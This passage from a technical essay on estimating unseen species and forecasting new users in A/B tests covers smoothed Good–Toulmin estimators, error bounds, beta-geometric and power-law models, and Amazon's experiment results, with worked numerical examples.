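A fraction can also grow without limit, because its denominator can reach zero. Chance could easily have made φ₃ 100 instead of 90 and φ₄ 45 instead of 50. The four-count forecast would then have been about 1,296 at r = 3 and infinite at r = 4.45. PreSeq has a setting that discards the higher counts, and *BUTTERFLY*, a paper on counting RNA molecules in single cells, notes that this can stabilise the calculation.

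PreSeq did well when Schmitz and Rahmann tested it on nine kinds of simulated population, each with 100,000 individuals of 10,000 species. It produced an answer every time, and it was among the most accurate methods for the two populations whose abundances follow a power law or something close to it. They consider it accurate for samples up to ten times the size of the pilot (r = 9). Some users are more cautious. *Breath to Genome*, a study of DNA collected from whales' breath, cut off its PreSeq curves at five times the existing data.

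### Cutting the series at random

Orlitsky and colleagues took a different route, one that let them prove how large the error could be. They cut the Good–Toulmin series off after a random number of terms, L, and averaged over L. Term k then survives with probability P(L ≥ k), which gives the smoothed Good–Toulmin estimator:

U = rφ₁P(L ≥ 1) − r²φ₂P(L ≥ 2) + r³φ₃P(L ≥ 3) − …

L can follow any distribution over the whole numbers. Efron and Thisted's damped series turns out to be the case in which L is the number of heads from coins with a 1/(1 + r) chance of heads. The version with the best guarantee in Orlitsky and colleagues' paper uses coins with a 2/(2 + r) chance instead. For a three-week forecast that is 0.4, and with four tosses the calculation is:

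| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good–Toulmin term | 1,500 | −1,620 | 2,430 | −4,050 |
| P(L ≥ k) | 0.8704 | 0.5248 | 0.1792 | 0.0256 |
| Product | 1,305.6 | −850.2 | 435.5 | −103.7 |

The products add up to 787. Users who came on five, six or seven days add nothing to this total, because four tosses can't produce more than four heads.

The number of tosses comes from a trade-off. At r = 3, each extra toss multiplies Orlitsky and colleagues' bound on the bias by 0.6 and their bound on the noise by 1.8. More data make the noise relatively smaller, so a larger pilot can afford more tosses. With n observations in the pilot, their rule is

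½ log₃(nr²/(r − 1)),

which for the 1,810 active days is 4.1. They round up, and five tosses would give 803. Eriksson rounds down, which gives the four used here.

They also supply the rule that Efron and Thisted lacked. For the older coin, the rule uses a base-2 logarithm and gives seven tosses in the running example. This version gave 785 in the section on Shakespeare. Seven tosses of the older coin and four of the new one both count 87% of the rarest users, but the new coin reduces the standard error from noise in the pilot from 117 to 99.

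Averaging is essential. Orlitsky and colleagues prove that if we stop the series at a fixed term, there is some population for which the error remains a substantial fraction of the largest possible number of new users, however much data we have.

The researchers tested the method on real data by hiding part of a collection and using the rest to forecast how many different types the whole contained. One collection had 1,221 bacterial samples from human forearms, belonging to 182 types, and another had a million Americans with 100,328 different surnames. The forecasts were reasonably accurate from 20% of the data (r = 4), and better than those of the older estimators they tried.

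### The log n limit

Orlitsky and colleagues measure error relative to nr, the expected number of observations in the follow-up, because that is how many new users would appear if every observation were of someone new. They prove that, for any population, the expected squared error divided by (nr)² is at most a constant times n^(−1/r). Since n^(−1/r) equals exp(−(ln n)/r), the bound depends on how r compares with the logarithm of n, and forecasts can be accurate for r up to some multiple of log n.

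They also prove that no method can do fundamentally better. Suppose a service has at most k users, each responsible for at least 1/k of its activity. If the follow-up contains several times k observations, nearly everyone will have appeared by the end. Adding an accurate forecast of new users to the number already seen would then give an accurate count of the whole population.

But, as the previous section noted, no method can reliably count such a population from much fewer than k/log k observations. Too many users don't appear in the pilot, and populations of quite different sizes can produce nearly the same counts. Since nr is about k and n must be at least about k/log k, r can't be much more than log k.

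The theorems leave the constants unspecified, so log n isn't a precise cut-off, but it shows how slowly a forecast's reach grows with more data. For 1,810 active days, log n is 7.5. Doubling it would take about 3.3 million active days, the square of 1,810.

The limit helps to explain why two smoothed Good–Toulmin estimators did poorly in Schmitz and Rahmann's tests. They sometimes gave no answer, and they greatly overestimated the number of species when the sample contained only 1% to 5% of the population. Those samples had 1,000 to 5,000 individuals, and r was between 19 and 99, far above the logarithms of the sample sizes, which were about 7 to 8.5.

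The tests may also have been unfair to the method. Neither version used the improved coin. For the version in which L follows a Poisson distribution, Schmitz and Rahmann print Orlitsky and colleagues' rule without its logarithm. This may be a misprint, but if their program also left out the logarithm, that version had almost no damping.

Valiant and Valiant gave a guarantee for a linear-programming forecast at about the same time. Orlitsky and colleagues point out that the guarantee's bound on the squared error shrinks only in proportion to r/log n, much more slowly than n^(−1/r) when r is small.

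### How much data it takes to halve the error

Orlitsky and colleagues' upper and lower bounds had different exponents, so the best achievable error for a given r was unknown. Polyanskiy and Wu (2019), in *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation*, determined this error up to logarithmic factors. The squared error relative to (nr)² shrinks as n^(−2/(r+1)) for r above 1 and as 1/n for r up to 1. The ordinary Good–Toulmin estimator already achieves the 1/n rate.

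Taking the square root gives a more practical version. The typical error shrinks as n^(−1/(r+1)), so halving it takes 2^(r+1) times as much data:

| r | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed to halve the error | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times | 64 times | 1,024 times |

These figures ignore the logarithmic factors and apply to the worst population for each amount of data.

The proof starts from the statistician Lucien Le Cam's standard method for showing that a problem is hard, which is to find two populations that produce nearly indistinguishable data but require very different forecasts. Any forecasting method must then be badly wrong about at least one of them. Polyanskiy and Wu showed that, for a broad class of problems, finding the worst such pair and finding the best weights for the counts are two forms of the same optimisation problem. The gap between the two populations'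 correct forecasts therefore also indicates how well the best weights perform.

One of their results is relevant to Gravel's approach, which treats the final sample as a collection that already exists and the pilot as a random part of it. If that collection could contain anything, the guarantee would be only n^(−1/r), which at r = 3 is n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2). The better rate is possible because random sampling makes some collections very unlikely.

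Polyanskiy and Wu also constructed an estimator that achieves the best rate, but Eriksson points out that its forecast can change when the data are reordered, and that the logarithmic factor makes its guarantee worthless for realistic amounts of data. In the running example, n^(−1/2) is 0.024, but the guarantee multiplies this by (ln n)⁴, or about 3,200, and by another constant. Always forecasting zero new users would give a relative error of at most about 1.

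### Choosing weights for the worst population

Eriksson's estimator for r above 1 is again a weighted sum of the frequency counts, H₁φ₁ + H₂φ₂ + …, but the weights come from minimising a bound on the worst-case error.

Consider a user who appears λ times per pilot on average. We can calculate how much such a user adds to the forecast on average, and how much they should add. Dividing the difference by λ gives the bias per expected observation:

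b(λ) = exp(−λ) |1 − exp(−rλ) − Σₖ Hₖλᵏ/k!| / λ.

Now imagine an opponent who designs the population to make the forecast as wrong as possible. The opponent has n expected observations to distribute among users, and the most damaging choice is to spend them all on users with the largest b(λ). The total bias is therefore at most n times that largest value. The same argument limits the variance, using

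v(λ) = exp(−λ) (1 − exp(−rλ) + Σₖ Hₖ²λᵏ/k!) / λ.

The bound on the expected squared error is

G = (n × largest b)² + n × largest v.

G is convex in the weights (roughly, bowl-shaped), so a computer can find its minimum without getting stuck in a local one. Eriksson proves that G is never more than six times the true worst-case squared error. The worst-case squared error of Eriksson's weights is therefore at most six times that of any other fixed weights.

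For the running example at r = 3, even a rough minimisation by hand works well. With the weights 2.92, −6.05 and 5.22 on the first three counts and zero on the rest, the forecast is

1,460 − 1,089 + 470 = 841.

The exact minimum would use slightly different weights and have a guarantee at least as good. The square root of each bound gives the largest typical error that the guarantee allows:

| Weights | Bound used | Typical error at most |
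|---|---|---|
| Four coin tosses (forecast 787) | Orlitsky and colleagues | 1,040 |
| Four coin tosses (forecast 787) | Eriksson's G | 716 |
| 2.92, −6.05, 5.22 (forecast 841) | Eriksson's G | 214 |

Most of the improvement comes from smaller forecast errors, not better proofs. The coin-tossing version does worst when the population consists entirely of people who almost never visit. All 1,810 observations would then be of different people, and the follow-up should bring 5,430 more. The four-toss forecast would be 4,726, which is 704 too low, while the forecast from the three weights above would be only 145 too low.

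Eriksson also compares the estimators' guarantees over a range of r and pilot sizes. The guarantee for Eriksson's estimator is much better than the smoothed estimator's, and the one for Polyanskiy and Wu's is so weak that it falls outside some of the plots. In simulations with populations of nearly equally common species, Eriksson's estimator had the smallest worst-case error. The smoothed estimator was better when almost nothing was left to discover, and Polyanskiy and Wu's was competitive when no species were common.

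For a fixed r above 1, the new estimator also improves on Polyanskiy and Wu's upper bound by several powers of log n. Eriksson proved this with substantial help from Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The estimator is still subject to the log n limit, so Eriksson assumes a power-law tail to forecast further ahead.

### What a guarantee means for one data set

The guarantee of 214 users holds on average over many possible pilots, so the error in any one forecast can be larger. By Chebyshev's inequality, the error exceeds twice that size in at most a quarter of pilots. An experimenter could therefore report 841 ± 428 with at least 75% confidence, without assuming anything about how many rare users there are.

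The margin is wide partly because it has to cover populations that the data already make implausible. The coin-tossing version has its worst error when no user comes back, but 400 of the 900 users in the running example did. Another bound from Orlitsky and colleagues accounts for the number of distinct users. With 900 users seen and at most 1,500 to come, it reduces their figure of 1,040 to about 440.

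A weak guarantee is therefore little reason to reject a forecast, since the real population may be much easier to forecast than the worst one. If the experimenter assumes that no user is rarer than some minimum, Eriksson's method can exclude rarer users and choose weights that suit the remaining cases. To get a narrower margin without that assumption, Eriksson suggests estimating the variance from the counts and ignoring the bias. This gives 841 ± 233 in the running example, and such intervals had close to the intended coverage in most of Eriksson's simulations.

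In the theorems, a forecast counts as accurate when its error is small compared with nr, which is 5,430 here. An error of 10% of nr is 543 users, more than half of the forecast.

The guarantees also require that habits stay the same and that people arrive independently. Eriksson extends the bound to people who arrive in groups. If the 1,810 active days had come from groups of 30, such as school classes, the bound on the typical error with the same three weights would be about 830.

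### New users who come back

An app developer may care more about regular users than about people who open the app once. In *Optimal Prediction of the Number of Unseen Species with Multiplicity*, Hao and Li (2020) give this as one reason to forecast how many new users will appear at least μ times in the follow-up. They describe the problem as new, but *Estimating the number of species to attain sufficient representation* (2016) had already forecast how many species would appear at least a given number of times in a larger sample. In one of its tests, with five times as much data, the error was 1% for species seen at least once and 23% for those seen at least 20 times.

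Hao and Li prove that forecasts are possible for r up to about (log n)/μ and not beyond, again ignoring constants. Requiring two appearances instead of one therefore halves how far ahead a forecast can reach. They tested their estimator on simulated samples of 5,000 observations, for which log n is 8.5, with r between 1 and 10. It worked well for μ up to 3 and gave meaningful results for μ = 5, but not for μ = 8.

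Without damping, the forecast for μ = 2 is

r²φ₂ − 2r³φ₃ + 3r⁴φ₄ − 4r⁵φ₅ + …

For one week in the running example, this is 180 − 180 + 150 − 120 + 100 − 180 = −50, an impossible answer even though r is only 1. This is again largely due to the 30 everyday users, who contribute the final −180.

For three weeks, Hao and Li's damped version forecasts that 384 new users will be active on at least two days. But the two populations from the previous section, which both fit the pilot counts exactly, give very different answers:

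| New users in three weeks | Small population | Large population |
|---|---|---|
| Active at least once | 711 | 889 |
| Active on at least two days | 379 | 157 |

The large population brings more new users but fewer who return, because most of its newcomers visit only about once in three years. An experimenter who needs a certain number of people in a test could plan with either column, but a developer who wants regular users would need to know which is closer to the truth, and a week of data isn't enough to tell.

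## 2022: A/B tests and models of a fixed pool of users

In an A/B test, a user's first trigger determines which version they will see for the rest of the test. *Improved prediction of future user activity in online A/B testing* (Masoero, Beraha and colleagues, 2024) describes the assignment as a coin toss. Each version therefore has its own growing group of users, and an experimenter has to forecast the growth of each group separately.

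If each user supplies one independent measurement, the width of a confidence interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of users. Going from 900 users to 1,300 makes the interval 17% narrower, and halving the original width takes 3,600. A short test may also provide little information about occasional visitors because, as Masoero and colleagues point out, very active users are over-represented at the start. But if the new version is better, a long test delays its release.

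One way to forecast the number of new users is to assume a fixed pool of N people whose propensities to appear follow a curve with one or two adjustable parameters. Fisher did this for butterflies with a gamma curve, then let its shape parameter go to zero. Market researchers and geneticists used such models before anyone applied them to A/B tests.

### Repeat buyers and rare variants

In *The Pattern of Consumer Purchases*, Ehrenberg (1959) showed that the negative binomial distribution fits purchases of everyday consumer goods. The model is Fisher's, with households in place of species, each buying at a steady rate. Ehrenberg had an advantage over Corbet because a consumer panel lists every household in it, including those that bought nothing.

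Let m be the average number of purchases per household in one period and k the shape parameter. The share of households that buy nothing in one period is (1 + m/k)⁻ᵏ, and the share that buy nothing in two periods is (1 + 2m/k)⁻ᵏ. The difference is the share that buy nothing in the first period but something in the second.

Suppose 1,000 households make an average of 0.75 purchases each per quarter, with k = 0.25. In the first quarter 293 of them buy, and in the second 92 of the other 707 do. Since sales are steady, 92 of the first quarter's buyers must buy nothing in the second. Under the model no household's buying habits have changed, though a manager might conclude from these figures that the brand had lost almost a third of its customers and gained a similar number of new ones.

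*Repeat-Buying* (Ehrenberg, 1988) reports that the theory works for products from aviation fuel to toilet soap, as long as total sales have no marked trend. Ehrenberg wrote that of the "thousand and one variables" that might affect buyers, 999 usually don't matter. But the theory fails for very short periods. He suspected that separate purchases were the wrong thing to count and suggested counting weeks with a purchase, much as a website can count active days instead of visits.

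Another difficulty is that some households may never buy the product. Firer, in *Never-buyers of consumer non-durables*, offers this as one possible reason why surveys find so many non-buyers. The other is that buyers are a mixture of at least two kinds, those loyal to one brand and those who switch. The difference matters for a forecast because never-buyers will not turn up later, but a fitted curve may treat them as people who buy very rarely.

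The negative binomial can also describe online activity. In *Upscaling human activity data*, Tovo, Stivanello and colleagues fitted it to random samples of 5% of the emails in a data set to estimate the total number of senders. The average error was about 0.1% for email senders, 3% for Twitter hashtags and 6% for the vocabulary of Wikipedia articles. To fit these data they needed a negative shape parameter, as Efron and Thisted did for Shakespeare. These errors are small for r = 19, although a random sample is easier to extrapolate from than the first few days of a test.

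*Estimating the number of unseen variants in the human genome* (Ionita-Laza, Lange and Laird, 2009) replaced the gamma curve with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The resulting beta-binomial model suits data in which a variant is either present or absent in each sample, just as a user is either active or inactive on each day.

They estimated that sequencing about 350 people would find all variants with a frequency of at least 1%. That is plausible, since 350 people carry 700 copies of most chromosomes, and a 1% variant has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being missing from all 700. For variants with a frequency of at least 0.1%, sequencing about 150 people would find 80%, but finding all of them would take more than 3,000 people. A variant at exactly 0.1% has only a one-in-four chance of appearing among 150 people, so the 80% figure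 depends on most of these variants being well above 0.1%.

### The beta-geometric model

Richardson and colleagues had less data. Their method uses only the number of users first seen on each day, and it allows the size of the pool to be unknown.

In this model, each person has a fixed daily chance π of appearing. The person's first day then follows a geometric distribution, so it is day t with probability π(1 − π)ᵗ⁻¹. The data are censored for people who do not appear during the pilot, since we know only that their first day comes later. The value of π varies across the pool according to a Beta distribution with parameters a and b and mean a/(a + b).

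We need the chance that someone who missed the pilot also misses the follow-up. Each day that a person stays away is evidence that their π is low. With a Beta distribution, accounting for this evidence is simple, because each missed day adds 1 to b. After the pilot, the chances of the people not yet seen therefore follow a Beta distribution with parameters a and b + D₀. The probability that one of them stays away for another day is

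(b + D₀)/(a + b + D₀).

If they do, b goes up by 1 again. Multiplying these probabilities over the D₁ days of the follow-up gives the chance of staying unseen throughout:

q = (b + D₀)/(a + b + D₀) × (b + D₀ + 1)/(a + b + D₀ + 1) × … × (b + D₀ + D₁ − 1)/(a + b + D₀ + D₁ − 1).

With n₀ people not yet seen, the expected number of new users is n₀(1 − q).

Suppose the pool in the running example has N = 9,900 users, of whom 9,000 are unseen. Setting a = 0.06 and b = 2.234 reproduces the 259 users of day 1 and comes within two users of the total of 900.

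| Users first seen on day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 259 | 164 | 128 | 106 | 91 | 80 | 72 |
| Model | 259 | 176 | 132 | 106 | 88 | 75 | 66 |

For a one-week follow-up, q is 0.9654, so the forecast is 9,000 × 0.0346 = 311 new users. For a three-week follow-up, q is 0.9293 and the forecast is 636 new users (311 in week 2, 189 in week 3 and 136 in week 4).

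Under the same parameters, people first seen later are less likely to be seen on any given day. The average daily chance is 32% for people first seen on day 1, 11% for those first seen on day 7, and 0.65% for those still unseen.

I chose these two parameters by matching two totals. Richardson and colleagues instead use all seven daily counts and allow for uncertainty about a and b. They start from a prior distribution proportional to (a + b)^(−5/2), which expresses no preference about the average of π and almost none about its spread. Then they simulate:

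1. Draw a pair of values for a and b from the posterior distribution, which weighs each pair by the prior and by how well it explains the daily counts.
2. Calculate q from that pair.
3. Draw the number of people who stay unseen from a binomial distribution with n₀ trials and probability q, and subtract it from n₀.

They repeat this, typically 1,000 times, and use the median as the forecast. Each draw is independent, so they don't need to check whether a Markov chain has converged, which is useful for a company that runs many tests automatically.

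In the running example, the values of a and b that best fit all seven days give forecasts of about 322 and 661, slightly higher than before. Even the rougher fit in the table differs from the observed counts by no more than chance could easily produce, so seven daily totals don't determine the curve precisely.

In a large test they determine it much more precisely, if the curve is right. Richardson and colleagues show one experiment in which the 1,000 simulated forecasts nearly coincide. But the simulation assumes the Beta shape, so close agreement between the draws doesn't mean that the forecast is accurate.

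### How many people to put in the pool

If only registered users can take part, the company knows n₀. Otherwise, Richardson and colleagues set it to λ times the number of users already seen. They tuned λ on four past experiments and chose 10. In their illustrative experiment, the median forecast for week 2 hardly changed as λ varied from 8 to 30.

The running example behaves in the same way. For each row below, I matched a and b to the same two totals:

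| λ | People not yet seen | New users in one week | New users in three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 253 | 459 |
| 10 | 9,000 | 311 | 636 |
| No limit | No limit | 319 | 661 |

A pool of 900 is too small, because the model starts to run out of people. Adding people beyond 9,000 makes almost no difference, because the Beta curve can give any number of them a near-zero chance of visiting each day. With λ = 10, nearly half of the pool has a daily chance below one in a million, or less than one visit every 2,700 years on average. So the figure of 9,900 shouldn't be read as an estimate of how many users the service has.

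With no limit on the pool, the expected number of new users on day t becomes 533/(t + 1.06). This is Gravel's first-order harmonic curve shifted by about two days.

The choice of λ matters for very long forecasts. An experimenter who wants 3,600 users, enough to halve the confidence interval, would wait about nine years with λ = 10 and less than four with an unlimited pool. With λ = 1, the pool contains only 1,800 people, so the test would never reach 3,600 users. For planning, these forecasts are useful only as a reason to look for another way to make the test more precise.

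### Fitting the same curve to the frequency counts

The beta-binomial forecast uses the same q. *More for less* derives the formula, which in the notation used here is

U = φ₁(D₀ + b − 1)/(aD₀) × (1 − q).

Everything before (1 − q) is an estimate of n₀. The two methods therefore use the same curve, but Ionita-Laza and colleagues estimate n₀ from φ₁, the number of users seen exactly once, and fit a and b to the frequency counts. If φ₁ were zero, the forecast would be zero for a follow-up of any length.

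In the running example, the best fit has b at about 1.9 and pushes a towards zero, the lowest value allowed. As a shrinks, the estimated pool grows without limit, so the model, which assumes a fixed pool, fits these data best when that pool is infinitely large. Each person in the pool also becomes less likely to appear, and the forecasts settle at 342 for one week and 707 for three.

Even then the fit is poor, because two parameters aren't enough to describe both ends of the table. The curve implies that about 450 users came on one day and 11 came every day, but the actual counts are 500 and 30.

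### The tests at Amazon

Richardson and colleagues tested their method on experiments that Amazon had run in the United States over the previous year. Of these, 1,961 lasted at least two weeks and 976 lasted at least four. They used the first seven days of each experiment to forecast how many people would first appear in week 2 and how many in week 4.

Richardson and colleagues compared the method with several others. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of 500 decision trees, on the earlier half of the experiments to predict later counts from the first week's. The log-linear method fits a straight line to the logarithm of the daily counts and extends it. They tested all the methods on the later half of the experiments, 981 for week 2 and 488 for week 4. They also tried standard time-series models, but seven days provided too little data and the predictions were poor.

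They ran a second, much smaller test on public data, where only ten experiments had complete daily counts for two weeks and eight had them for four weeks. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true number, a measure that small experiments can inflate.

| | Amazon, week 2 | Amazon, week 4 | Public, week 2 | Public, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-geometric | 32.6% | 84.6% | 12.8% | 15.3% |
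| Random forest | 44.1% | 165.2% | 22.8% | 50.4% |
| Censored Weibull | 49.2% | 139.7% | 32.4% | 71.0% |
| Neural network | 4,650% | 490% | 47.6% | 115.9% |
| Log-linear | 572,000% | 11 trillion % | 19.1% | 67.9% |

(The censored Weibull method also uses a pool with λ = 10, but with a different curve for the time until someone first appears.)

The beta-geometric model has the lowest percentage error in every column. Its average error of 85% in week 4 is still large, but that column counts only people who first appeared that week. In the running example, the model predicts 136 such people, so an 85% error would be about 116 users in a test that already had 900 after its first week.

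The beta-geometric model's advantage over the random forest mostly disappears under root mean square error, which gives the largest experiments the most weight. In week 2 the forest's error was slightly lower, at 705,000 users against 711,000, and the neural network's was lower still, at 564,000. In week 4 the beta-geometric model had a lower error than the forest, at 501,000 against 549,000. The case for using it instead of a forest is therefore strongest for ordinary-sized experiments and for companies that don't have a thousand past experiments to train on.

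Exponential growth can explain why the log-linear method's errors are so large. If an experiment starts slowly and its daily count doubles throughout the first week, the fitted line keeps doubling it, and the forecast for day 28 is about two million times the day-7 count. When arrivals fall, the method forecasts too few new users. In the running example, it assumes a drop of about 18% every day and forecasts only 215 new users in one week and 270 in three.

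The public test is too small to rank the methods. The forest and the neural network were also at a disadvantage in it, because Richardson and colleagues had trained them on Amazon's experiments. This reflects a real weakness: such methods need past experiments that resemble the new one. The beta-geometric model needs no past experiments if n₀ is known, and only a few to choose λ if n₀ is unknown. By the time of the paper, Amazon was already using this model to predict the sample sizes of its experiments.

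### Why the forecasts tend to be too low

The beta-geometric forecasts at Amazon tended to be too low. Richardson and colleagues suggest that the pool of potential users may have been growing while the experiments ran.

Growth may well be part of the reason, but the running example suggests another. Its counts are consistent with a closed population and stable habits, and linear programming showed that for any such population matching them, the expected number of new users in one week is between 358 and 367. The beta-geometric forecast is 311, or 322 with the better fit. The table of first appearances shows a shortfall by day 7, when the model predicts 66 new users and 72 were observed, and the gap continues into week 2. A Beta curve can therefore give a low forecast even when nobody joins the pool. I don't know how much this contributed at Amazon, where the true mix of users is unknown.

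A pool that is too small can cause a much larger shortfall. Masoero and colleagues simulated populations of a million people in which the nth most active person has an n^(−τ) chance of appearing each day, with τ between 0.6 and 0.9. They forecast 50 days ahead from a short pilot. The beta-geometric model did so much worse than the leading methods that they left it out of their plots.

The paper doesn't report the model's pool size, but by a rough calculation, λ = 10 would make the forecast at least a third too low. With τ = 0.6, a five-day pilot should contain about 3,100 users, and the next 50 days should bring nearly 29,000 more. The pool would have about 31,000 unseen people after the pilot, so almost all of them would have to appear. But only about 1.9% of the people not yet seen arrived each day during the pilot, and in this model that percentage can't rise. Even if it never fell, the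 model would forecast only about 19,000 new users.

A pool ten times the number of users already seen is plenty when arrivals of new users drop as fast as they do in the running example. In the simulated population, arrivals barely drop during the pilot, so the pool would need to be far larger. Masoero and colleagues object to fixed pools partly because the right upper limit can differ enormously between experiments and is hard to estimate in advance.

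## 2022 to 2026: Models with no fixed pool of users

A fixed pool limits how many new users can appear. If 900 people from a pool of 1,800 have already come, at most 900 more can. Beraha and colleagues point out that if everyone in the pool has some chance of coming each day, the number of new users must eventually reach this limit, and new arrivals then stop. Expected arrivals must also fall at a minimum speed. They never rise from one day to the next, and their total cannot exceed the size of the pool. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, expected arrivals on day d must eventually fall below any positive multiple of 1/d.

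With a power-law tail, where users who appear less often are more numerous, arrivals fall more slowly than that. On day d they are roughly proportional to d^(α−1), where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.4, daily arrivals fall by about a third each time the day number doubles, and the total number of users grows without limit. Any real service has a finite number of potential users, but a forecast for a few weeks can ignore where the tail stops, so nobody has to guess the size of the pool.

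### The simplest power-law forecast

Suppose the number of users who average more than x appearances per pilot is proportional to x^(−α). Dividing x by 100 then multiplies the number of such users by 100^α, which is 10 if α is 0.5. The number of distinct users seen by time t grows as t^α.

This makes α easy to estimate. A quantity that grows as t^α is growing, at the end of the pilot, at a rate of αS per pilot length. The Good–Turing argument says that new users are arriving at about φ₁ per pilot length. Setting the two equal gives α = φ₁/S. The pilot and follow-up together are 1 + r times as long as the pilot, so the forecast is

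U = S((1 + r)^α − 1).

Eriksson recommends this version. Corbet had already noticed that the ratio seemed to stay constant as a collection grew. For his butterflies, the ratio is 118/620, or 0.19. The forecast for a second trip is 87 new species, compared with 75 from Good–Toulmin and 94 from Fisher's log series.

In the running example, α is 500/900, or 0.556. The forecast is 423 new users in week 2 and 1,044 in weeks 2 to 4 combined.

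Both figures are probably too high, because the pilot doesn't look much like a pure power law. With α = 0.556, such a law implies 111 users seen exactly twice, but there were 180. It also implies 305 users on day 1, but only 259 came. The week-2 forecast is above even the wider range of about 320 to 405 that linear programming gave after allowing for noise in the counts.

*Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations* (Favaro and Naulet, 2021) uses the same formula with a maximum likelihood estimate of α, which is based on all the frequency counts, not just φ₁. For the running example, this estimate is about 0.65, which gives 509 new users in week 2, more than the Poisson model's ceiling of 500. If the tail followed the law exactly, the two estimates of α would nearly agree. They disagree here partly because nobody can be active on more than seven days in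 a week, and the resulting lack of heavier users shifts the maximum likelihood estimate toward a longer tail.

### What the power law buys

Favaro and Naulet proved that if the tail follows a power law, forecasts can stay accurate far beyond r of about log n, the limit without assumptions about rare users (n is the number of observations in the pilot). Their forecast is accurate as long as log r, rather than r itself, is small compared with n^(α/2)/√(log n). They also proved that no method can do much better. Once log r exceeds roughly n^(α/2) log n, no method beats always predicting zero new users.

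Eriksson proved a similar guarantee for the simpler estimate φ₁/S, with log r allowed to approach n^(α/2). For the 1,810 active days and α = 0.556, n^(α/2) is about 8, compared with 7.5 for log n. Ignoring constants, the limit on r would be on the order of e⁸, or 3,000.

One week of data is not a sound basis for forecasting 3,000 weeks, because the theorems require the power law to hold closely even for users far too rare to have appeared in the pilot. Favaro and Naulet note that data can refute a power law but never confirm it, so they want outside evidence about how the data arise. In their simulations with α = 0.8, where the assumption held, a sample of 1,000 was enough for a satisfactory forecast at r = 10,000. They expect smoothed versions of the Good–Toulmin estimator to do better for r below 1. In Eriksson's tests on real data, the power-law forecasts were not consistently better even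 at large r.

Eriksson's guarantee also covers people who arrive in groups, if no group has more than B members. The bound on the squared error grows in proportion to B. For people who arrive one at a time, Eriksson adds a prediction interval, proved with substantial help from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. In the running example, the interval is 423 ± 57 for week 2 and 1,044 ± 126 for weeks 2 to 4. These margins account for chance variation in the counts and in the estimate of α, but not for a tail with a different shape, which the mismatch in φ₂ suggests is the larger problem here.

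### An endless list of users

Beraha, Masoero and colleagues (2024), in *A Nonparametric Bayes Approach to Online Activity Prediction*, keep the power-law tail but build a full model of daily activity around it. The model contains an endless list of users, each with a fixed daily chance of being active. The number of users whose chance is above x is, on average,

K(x^(−α) − 1).

The shape parameter α again controls how quickly rare users multiply, and K sets the overall level. Subtracting 1 makes the number zero at x = 1, since no daily chance can exceed 100%. With α = 0.4 and K = 391, values that suit the running example, the list begins like this:

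| Daily chance above | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 125 | 592 | 2,079 | 5,813 | 15,193 |

Far down the list, each tenfold drop in activity multiplies the number of users by about 2.5. The list is infinite, but the daily chances shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, in this case 261. This means about 261 people are active on an average day, and only finitely many appear in any finite period.

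### Expected arrivals on day d

As in the beta-geometric model, someone with a daily chance s is first seen on day d with probability (1 − s)^(d−1) s. To get the expected number of arrivals, we add this up over the list. The density of users at chance s is the rate at which the formula above falls as x increases, which is Kα s^(−1−α). Multiplying and integrating over s from 0 to 1 gives

Kα ∫ s^(−α) (1 − s)^(d−1) ds = Kα B(1 − α, d).

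B is the beta function, the name for integrals of this form. The arrivals on day d are the previous day's multiplied by (d − 1)/(d − α), so there is no need to evaluate B from scratch each day. With α = 0.4, the multipliers are 1/1.6 for day 2, 2/2.6 for day 3 and 3/3.6 for day 4.

Scaling the level so that week 1 brings 900 users gives:

| Users first seen on day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
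| Observed | 259 | 164 | 128 | 106 | 91 | 80 | 72 |
| Model with α = 0.4 | 261 | 163 | 125 | 105 | 91 | 81 | 74 |

No day is off by more than three users. Continuing the multiplication gives 68 arrivals on day 8 and 48 on day 14, for a total of 398 in week 2. Weeks 3 and 4 add 292 and 238, so the forecast for weeks 2 to 4 is 929. The fixed pool of 9,900 users gave 311 for week 2 and 636 for weeks 2 to 4.

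The model also reproduces most of the frequency counts, though less closely. Its expected counts are 517 users active on exactly one day and 155 on exactly two, compared with the actual 500 and 180. This mismatch helps explain why the forecasts of 398 and 929 are above the ranges of 358 to 367 and 711 to 889 that linear programming gave for populations matching the counts exactly. Both forecasts are within the wider ranges that allow for noise.

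One-day users make up 57% of the model's 900 users, although its α is only 0.4. Under this model, the ratio φ₁/S starts well above α and falls toward it slowly, to 0.49 after four weeks and 0.43 after a year. So in a short pilot that counts active days, φ₁/S makes the tail look heavier than it is, which is another reason to distrust the forecast of 423.

### The Indian buffet process

If K is a fixed number, the model is a version of the Indian buffet process, named after a story about customers who enter a restaurant with an endless buffet one at a time. Each customer takes some dishes that earlier customers have tried, favouring popular ones, and then a few that nobody has tried. Here the customers are days and the dishes are users.

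In the original process, a user seen on b of the first d days returns on the next day with probability b/(d + 1), and the average number of new users on day d is proportional to 1/d. This average falls too fast for the running example. Starting from 259 users on day 1, there would be about 130 new users on day 2 and a total of 672 for the week.

In the power-law version, the probability that a user returns becomes (b − α)/(d + 1 − α). After the pilot week, with α = 0.4, someone who came once has an 8% chance of coming on day 8, and someone who came every day has an 87% chance. Adding these chances over all 900 users gives an expected 191 returning users. With the 68 new ones, day 8 should have 259 active users, the same as the pilot's daily average.

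Camerlenghi and colleagues object that in all these models, once the analyst has chosen the parameters, the number of new users follows a Poisson distribution whose average depends only on how many days have passed. Suppose a company sets the parameters before a test so that the forecast for week 1 is 450 users, but 900 turn up. The forecast for week 2 is still 199, the same as if 450 or none had turned up. In practice, analysts fit the parameters to the pilot, so the 900 users affect the forecast only through the fitting.

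### Letting the pilot set the level

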